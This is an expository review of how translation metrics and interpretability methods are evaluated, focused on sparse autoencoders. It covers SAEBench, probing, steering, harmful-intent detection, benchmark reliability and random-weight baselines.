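The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares metrics with human judgements every year. In 2022, professional translators marked individual errors, and Freitag and colleagues found that BLEU and other word-overlap scores correlated poorly with the translators' judgements. Neural metrics, which learn from earlier human ratings, correlated better and held up across different kinds of text. In the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag and colleagues tell researchers to stop using BLEU.

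The best replacement depends on the decision it is meant to inform. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, while established metrics that use a human reference translation were better at scoring individual passages. Performance across a wide range of languages remained a major problem for both.

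Some translation systems now also use neural metrics to choose among many candidate translations, which can raise their scores on similar metrics by more than it improves the translation. Kocmi and colleagues (2025) warned of this bias in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, which ranked systems by automatic scores. They said the official ranking would be based on human evaluation and would replace the preliminary one.

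## Do training scores show that a sparse autoencoder is useful?

Training scores can show that a sparse autoencoder is badly made, but a good score is weak evidence that it is useful. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that helps researchers interpret a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. It approximates each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope each direction stands for one recognisable concept. Nobody has a verified list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers have mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reproduce the activations and how few directions they need.

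### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model's neurons, the individual numbers in its activations, are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. If only a few concepts are present at any moment, an autoencoder should be able to recover them.

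The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list h, with one entry for each learned direction, or latent. The decoder turns h back into x̂, an approximate copy of x. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give in *SAEBench*,

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

Training sets the values of W_E, W_D, b_E and b_D. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves most latents inactive. Each column of W_D is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus the constant b_D.

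Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of h).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes the autoencoder to use few latents, and λ sets its weight. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the entries of h smaller.

This procedure does not specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn. After training, a researcher or another language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description of the latent, such as "mentions of living rooms".

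### L0 and loss recovered

The two usual scores follow the two terms of the training objective. L0 is the average number of latents that are active at once. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when an experimenter replaces its activations with the autoencoder's copy:

loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (Horig − H0).

Each H is the model's average prediction loss, the logarithm of its perplexity. Horig is the loss of the unaltered model, H* is the loss with the copy, and H0 is the loss with the activations set to zero.

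Suppose that Horig is 2.0, H* is 2.4 and H0 is 10.0. Loss recovered is then (2.4 − 10.0) / (2.0 − 10.0), or 0.95. This score is nearly perfect only because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. The model's perplexity has still risen from about 7.4 to 11.0, which is a large loss of predictive ability.

An autoencoder can copy an activation vector more accurately if it uses more latents to do so, so developers of new designs have usually tried to recover more of the loss at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that even perfect scores would not be enough to show that an autoencoder is useful. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could in theory reproduce everything with an L0 of 1, for example by giving every possible activation vector its own latent, but it would explain nothing.

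Experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, show a milder version of the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

### The "mammal" latent that misses pigs

The sparsity penalty can also favour worse latents. Suppose that a model has a direction for "mammal", (1, 0), and another for "pig", (0, 1). Its activations are (1, 0) for a dog and (1, 1) for a pig, since a pig is also a mammal. An autoencoder with two latents can reproduce both perfectly in at least two ways:

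| Solution | Active on "dog" | Active on "pig" | L0 on "pig" | Penalty on "pig" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | mammal (1) | mammal (1) and pig (1) | 2 | 2λ |
| Absorption | mammal (1) | pig (1.41) | 1 | 1.41λ |

In the second solution, the pig latent points halfway between the two directions, so it supplies the "mammal" part by itself. The mammal latent now represents "mammals except pigs". This solution describes the model's concepts less well, but it has the same reconstruction error, a lower L0 and a lower training loss.

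In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption. They first trained an autoencoder on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latents for those two showed absorption, while the other two latents stayed correct.

Chanin and colleagues then looked at autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81 out of 1, but it was inactive on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the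 first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching it off had little effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not solve it. They warn that absorption matters most when someone relies on a latent to track something like bias or deception. Reading the passages on which a latent is active can reveal false alarms but not the cases the latent misses.

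### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to find out what the usual scores were missing. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the autoencoder's copy |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's description to predict which passages activate it |
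| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a known concept such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether latents for first letters miss words they should detect |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives the city's language as French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and spares other knowledge |
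| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms the detection of that class alone |

The measures differed most clearly on Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time. At the usual levels of sparsity, they reproduced activations somewhat less well than TopK and BatchTopK, the best designs by that standard, so a developer who chose by loss recovered would have rejected them. But they were best at separating concepts, and came first on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two tests that delete latents.

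The training scores still helped identify the weakest design. The original ReLU autoencoder had the worst loss recovered, and every other design also beat it on absorption, RAVEL and the two deletion tests. As with BLEU, it was easier to spot a bad system than to rank the good ones. However, the largest ReLU autoencoders were the best at detecting a concept with a single latent when L0 was above 200.

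As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also got worse at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a large dictionary splits a concept into fragments, so that deleting a few latents no longer removes all of it. The decline in removing spurious correlations persisted when they deleted more than 20 latents, which counts against the simpler explanation that deleting 20 is a smaller change to a larger autoencoder.

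It is unclear how far the ranking of designs carries over to other models. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, Matryoshka lost its advantage at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model may represent concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

Several of the measures also only partly test real use. One involves finding the first letter of a word, which nobody needs an autoencoder to do, and the test for spurious correlations starts with a classifier that the experimenters deliberately biased. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic, and acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks. SAEBench can therefore help someone choose between autoencoders, but not decide whether to use one at all.

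### Probing

Showing that a sparse autoencoder is useful requires comparing it with methods that don't use one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for probes, which classify text using a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents whose activity differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared it with five standard classifiers that used the raw activations.

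They imitated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on separate validation data, and only then checks its result on the test data. If they had instead reported the best of many autoencoder probes on the test data, some would have won by luck. They ran the procedure with and without autoencoder probes among the options to see whether including them helped.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected a larger benefit under difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful concepts might protect a classifier from overfitting. But autoencoder probes gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some training labels were wrong.

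They also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When the experimenters translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. This showed that the description "mentions of living rooms", which had seemed right, was too broad.

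The result also depended on how much effort went into the competing methods. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one biology dataset, using latents from every token in a prompt rather than only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probe a good way to combine information across tokens too, and the share fell to 8.7%. In a blog post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that early results repeatedly looked promising until they found a strong baseline.

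Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, when developers were steadily improving reconstruction. Probing performance rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. They note that probing is itself a proxy for usefulness, but consider it a better one than reconstruction error.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, for example by adding the direction for "baseball" so that the model mentions baseball in its answers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and detection on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from published descriptions of autoencoder latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

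A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. An answer that talks about baseball but ignores the question therefore gets a low overall score.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
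| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, and ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' method, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means, a much simpler method, averages the activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Difference in means beat the autoencoder at both detection and steering, but prompting the model to mention the concept worked far better for steering than either method.

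Detection scores also poorly predicted steering scores. Using labelled examples to choose a better latent raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering. Across the eight activation-based methods scored on both tasks, the rank correlation between the two scores was only about 0.29.

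The interpretability of an autoencoder's latents is also a weak guide to its usefulness. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared interpretability scores with steering scores across many autoencoders and found a Kendall's τ of about 0.30. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.30 means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders is better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for very sparse autoencoders and sometimes reversed for less sparse ones.

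Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoder's poor result to bad descriptions of its latents. The automatic system that wrote these descriptions tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, so an experimenter might be steering with a good latent that has the wrong description.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up this possibility by replacing the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each site, they looked for latents that were active on posts with a certain tag and inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches that passed a further check for influence on the model's output. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent.

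On several forums, these latents steered about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, though not as well as prompting. That is a large improvement, and it shows that at least some latents have the effect their labels suggest. But the comparison with LoRA favours the latents, because AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well each method produces it, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the latents and kept the concepts that matched best. Their concepts also seem to have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The method also needs labelled data, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of an autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for checking what a latent means than for controlling a product.

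### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose the task of detecting when a user is asking for help with something harmful, which has an obvious safety use. In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training probes on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals). They tested the probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Some test prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

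They expected an ordinary linear probe to do better on familiar data and an autoencoder probe to do better on new kinds of data. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe was nearly perfect both on examples similar to the training data and on the new data, where its AUC was 0.999. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but were distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

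Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the original activations and on the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The probes trained on reconstructions had an AUC 0.0018 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on the new data. An average reconstruction score on ordinary text would barely reflect such a specific loss.

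Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the experiment reveals about autoencoders. In the online discussion of the update, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers benefit from depending on a few concepts, and there was never much reason to expect that they would. Smith and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of basic concepts, and they are no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should do better.

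Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that the size of the gap still counted against autoencoders, since a good set of concepts should have come close. Nanda had changed his own mind because of several failures, including those on probing and on removing dangerous knowledge, together with defects like absorption. Considering the results together seems right. A single failure may reflect a badly chosen task, but that explanation is less convincing when autoencoders lose on probing, steering and detecting harmful intent.

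As a result, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues advised researchers still working on autoencoders to spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out why autoencoders fail at tasks. The team later judged that it would have made much faster progress in 2024 if it had measured results on tasks instead of that trade-off. It had found designs with lower error, but could not tell how useful a lower error was or how low it needed to be.

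### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all three comparisons, the experimenter knew the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains most of the negative results. When researchers already know the concept, as in probing or steering, they can collect examples of it and train a method directly on them. They can't do this when they are trying to find the concept, such as an unexpected factor that biases a model's decisions or something in a set of medical notes that predicts a patient's outcome. They then need a list of candidates, which an autoencoder supplies.

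When the DeepMind team looked at which latents best separated harmful from harmless requests, one of the top latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by checking punctuation. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes in the comparison, so the linear probe's excellent result was partly due to the autoencoder.

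Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. A latent for ungrammatical text led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three language models differed from the label for a quarter of the 1,000 sentences checked. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation showed that text written by AI was more likely to end in a full stop than text written by people.

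But Kantamneni and colleagues could also reach both conclusions with logistic regression. For the punctuation problem, they ran the logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it may seem, because the researchers already knew what the autoencoder had found. A fair test of discovery would give the two methods to separate teams that don't know what is wrong with the data.

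Autoencoders also have a practical advantage over ordinary probes. A probe gives one direction that mixes together everything useful for the task, while an autoencoder splits the same information into many latents, often with published descriptions. Since the aim is to learn about the data, the autoencoder can come from a model other than the one under study. Smith and colleagues suggest using one from a small open model to check a dataset before training a larger model on it.

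## How reliable are the benchmarks for interpretability methods?

The benchmarks can usually separate very different interpretability methods, but they often can't rank similar ones, and a few of their measures give lower scores as quality improves. Before anyone asks what a score predicts, it should pass three simpler checks. It should be nearly the same when someone repeats the test, clearly higher for a real method than for a random or uninformed one, and higher for the better of two methods when researchers already know which is better. Passing these checks doesn't make a score useful, but a score that fails any of them is a poor basis for choosing a tool.

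### Rerunning the same test

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is the most thorough check so far. It audits six tests from SAEBench, which Chanin helped build. Most of the six measure something familiar, such as how well a few latents detect a concept, but the two that delete latents are more complicated.

For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the experimenters might train a classifier to recognise doctors using only male doctors and female non-doctors, so that it can rely on gender. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender, usually ten, and test the classifier on people whose gender and profession are unrelated. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to the bias that this restores. If a fair classifier gets 95% right and the biased one gets 65%, rising to 77% with the latents off, SCR is 12/30, or 0.4.

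Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of four professions. The experimenters switch off the latents that matter most to one probe, such as the one for nurses, and measure how much accuracy each probe loses. They then subtract the average loss of the other three probes from the loss of the targeted one. If the nurse probe loses 10 points and the others lose 2 on average, TPP is 0.08. TPP should be high when an autoencoder keeps each concept in a few latents of its own.

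Chanin ran every test five times on one widely used autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
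| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The measure called sae-probes is a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five.

The last column applies when a developer runs the test once on each of two autoencoders. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. Multiplying √2 by 2.78, the cutoff for a 95% test when the standard deviation comes from five runs, gives a threshold of about 3.93 times the standard deviation of a single score. A gap of 0.005 on sae-probes is therefore too small to show which autoencoder is better. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold.

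With ten latents, its standard setting, TPP had a standard deviation equal to 39% of its mean score. The standard deviation was only 0.010, about the same as for sparse probing with one latent, but the mean was just 0.025. Two TPP scores must differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the mean score itself.

### Scores for individual latents

Automated interpretability scores are very repeatable when averaged over 1,000 latents, as in the table, but much less stable for individual latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, such as the sample of passages or the language model that describes the latents.

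They summarised stability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent).

The variance within a latent measures how much its score changes between runs. If the latents' typical scores have a variance of 0.03 and repeated scores of the same latent have a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, while 0 means that a latent's score in one run gives no information about its score in the next. Estimates can also be slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor.

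The table shows the ICC for latents from Apertus-8B, the larger of two open models they tested:

| Score | New sample of passages | New text collection | New describing model | Reworded description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: predict the latent's activity on each token | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Detection: pick out the passages that activate it | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing: judge whether highlighted tokens are the right ones | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
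| Purity: check that the strongest activity fits the description | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

Rewording the description made little difference, except for fuzzing. But almost none of the earlier differences between latents reappeared with a new sample of passages from the same text collection. The last column shows that the latents differed consistently when the passages were held fixed, so those differences must have come largely from the passages. This is evidence against the other possible explanation for a low ICC, which is that the latents are all about equally good and there are few differences to reproduce.

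Some of the change in scores between text collections may be legitimate, since a latent for programming terms should score badly on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is much less plausible.

Average scores can be stable even when the rankings of individual latents are not. On Pythia-160M, the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But when van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring latents from each of two samples of passages, the two lists for simulation, detection and purity overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. Two random lists of ten, drawn from 250 latents, share 0.4 latents on average. A researcher who uses these scores to pick the most interpretable latents for steering may therefore be choosing more or less at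 random.

The procedure also affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the design for less than 7%. A difference between two papers' scores may therefore mostly reflect how each team ran the test. Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat the scoring with several samples of passages and publish a measure of stability with the result.

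### Telling similar autoencoders apart

SAEBench does worst at comparing small variations on one design, which is the comparison developers mostly make. Chanin trained each of four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times, changing only one setting between versions, and scored them throughout training. Variance in each of 34 measures could come from differences between the versions, the random start of each training run, or fluctuation during a run.

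The version accounted for more than 20% of the variance on only seven of the 34 measures, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were basic training statistics such as reconstruction error, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and one of the RAVEL scores for editing facts. On both SCR and TPP at ten latents, each of the three rounds of training produced a different winner.

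Reconstruction error is one of the most repeatable measures available, but the Matryoshka design, which did best on most of SAEBench's other tests, scored poorly on it. Developers may have relied on reconstruction error for so long partly because its results are so clear.

The measures also agreed with one another much less when the autoencoders were similar. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 across four autoencoders that differed widely in design and sparsity, but 0.08 across the four Matryoshka versions. Even within sparse probing, the rankings from one latent and from ten had a correlation of −0.4. Rankings of four items are crude, so the individual figures mean little, but a drop is expected because similar autoencoders have smaller real differences, and each measure's ranking of them mostly reflects its own noise.

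### Tests with a known answer

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests four leading designs on artificial data with 3,200 true features. These features are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 are active at a time. The paper gives each design exactly the right number of latents and the right sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not distinguish TopK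 from the others.

This setting is demanding because it has 32 features per dimension. Real autoencoders often have that many latents per dimension, but nobody knows whether real models have that many features. TopK's advantage may also be specific to artificial data, since TopK did not stand out when the same team tested it on a real model.

Chanin used a more structured artificial dataset to check whether SAEBench's other measures do better. It has 16,384 features, many of them arranged in trees, so that a narrow feature can be active only when a broader one is. He trained 35 autoencoders of five designs and measured their true quality by pairing latents with features and averaging the cosines. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and this true quality. For each measure, the three columns correspond to increasing numbers of latents:

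| Measure | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP for features the autoencoder should lack (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality fairly well, but its scores can get too close to the maximum to distinguish better autoencoders from worse ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

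The last row is a control. Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and miss the rest. A good measure shouldn't depend much on the missed features, but TPP tracked quality better on them than on the features the autoencoder was assumed to learn.

With ten latents, SCR's correlation with quality looks acceptable, at 0.65. But Chanin also tested a perfect autoencoder, whose latents were the true features, and at this setting it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. On altered versions of the dataset, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each of these figures comes from only five trained autoencoders.

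SCR and TPP also gave strange results on a real model. As training continued, TPP scores with 50 or more latents dropped for all four autoencoders, which differed widely, and SCR scores with ten latents dropped for two of them. These drops are weaker evidence on their own, because more training does not guarantee better latents. Absorption, for example, lowers the training loss but makes latents less accurate. The results on artificial data largely remove that doubt, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures. Without them, Matryoshka's lead on SAEBench depends on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

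Another way to create a known difference in quality is to damage a good autoencoder. Chanin shuffled the directions of a real autoencoder's latents, so that each latent was active at the right times but was paired with the wrong direction. The sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because neither test uses the directions. The score on RAVEL, which edits the model through the directions, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. This helps explain how a latent can be good for detection but useless for steering, as in AxBench. A score that doesn't depend on the directions is therefore a poor basis for choosing an autoencoder for steering.

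### Random baselines

Testing an interpretability method on something random became well known through work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp outlines, hardly did. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network, and people found them convincing because the edges belonged to the right object.

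In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The latents received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on which words are in the text. A latent that responds to one word is easy to describe and predict in either kind of model. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show by itself that a latent reflects something the model learned.

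*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the set-up, with a trained language model and an autoencoder that is partly random. One version keeps the latents' directions at their random starting values. Another keeps the encoder's weights random, which largely fixes what each latent responds to. A third lets the directions move, but only while their cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B:

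| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline comparison uses the best frozen version for each test. Those versions scored 0.69 on probing, 0.73 on editing, and 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.72, 0.72, and 0.90 for full training. No single frozen version did this well on all three tests. The one that matched full training on editing was 0.06 behind on probing, and the one that came closest on probing was far behind on editing.

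The claim that frozen versions "match" trained ones is also a little strong. Across two designs and three sets of activations, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

Guessing scores 0.50 on probing. A fully trained autoencoder scores 0.22 above that, and one with random directions scores 0.19 above it. The random one probably scores so high partly because the probe uses the best of about 74,000 latents, and some of them will line up with almost any concept by chance.

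### What a partly frozen autoencoder can learn

One could object that these baselines are not really uninformed, because a partly frozen network still learns. The encoder learns when to use each direction if the directions are frozen, and the activation thresholds and directions adapt if the encoder is frozen.

A nearly frozen latent can move further towards a real feature than the limit of 0.8 suggests. Let u be the latent's random starting direction and f the direction of a real feature at right angles to it. Then 0.8u + 0.6f has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with u, so the rule permits it. Its cosine with f is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

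*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* argues that such a latent will almost never reach a given feature, because the chance that any starting direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it is practically zero. This is correct for an exact match, but a latent may not need one to be useful. The results at a stricter limit of 0.95 are more informative. The highest possible cosine with the feature is then about 0.31, yet the autoencoder still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing. Learned alignment therefore probably explains some but not all of the baselines' success.

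Chanin tried a fully random autoencoder, adjusting only its threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the trained one. It did worse on all six tests:

| Test | Trained | Fully random |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |

This supports the reply, since SAEBench scores clearly separate a trained autoencoder from one that has learned nothing. But random weights can still score 0.744 on sparse probing, which would look respectable to a reader who didn't know the baseline was that high.

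Tests of single latents may also be unfair to autoencoders if they represent concepts with groups of latents. Probing with five latents instead of one favours full training somewhat more, with the best frozen versions 3 to 8% behind. But researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time, which requires individual latents to be meaningful.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents the results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders, and recommends training the three frozen versions alongside any new design. That seems a reasonable standard, provided that readers look at the size of the gap between the new design and the frozen versions on each test. If the new design wins only narrowly, it may still have learned a good deal, but the score can't show that it did.

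### Explanation metrics that disagree

The same problems affect feature attribution methods, such as saliency maps, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) used 17 metrics to compare 13 of these methods on models that read documents such as forms and receipts.

The choice of metric could reverse a method's ranking. Attention Rollout, which combines a model's attention weights across its layers, came first on robustness because its explanations changed least when the input changed slightly. It was among the worst on complexity, which rewards explanations that concentrate on a few parts of the input. These results are compatible because the two criteria measure different properties. Neither requires the explanation to be correct; for example, a method that gave the same explanation for every input would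 be perfectly robust.

Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement among metrics of faithfulness, many of which check whether the output changes when an experimenter removes the parts that the explanation marks as important. Several of these metrics showed moderate to strong agreement, and Occlusion, a simple method that hides one part of the input at a time, did best overall. Two faithfulness metrics failed outright. Monotonicity gives only a 0 or a 1, and it usually gave a 0 because slight noise is enough to produce one. Infidelity gave nearly all the methods almost the same score.

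Infidelity also failed a test with a known answer. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations and checked which metrics detected the damage. They worked with models that make predictions from tables of data and turned each explanation into a set of curves, one per feature. The curves for a house-price model might show that a large floor area adds €40,000 to the average prediction and an old roof subtracts €15,000.

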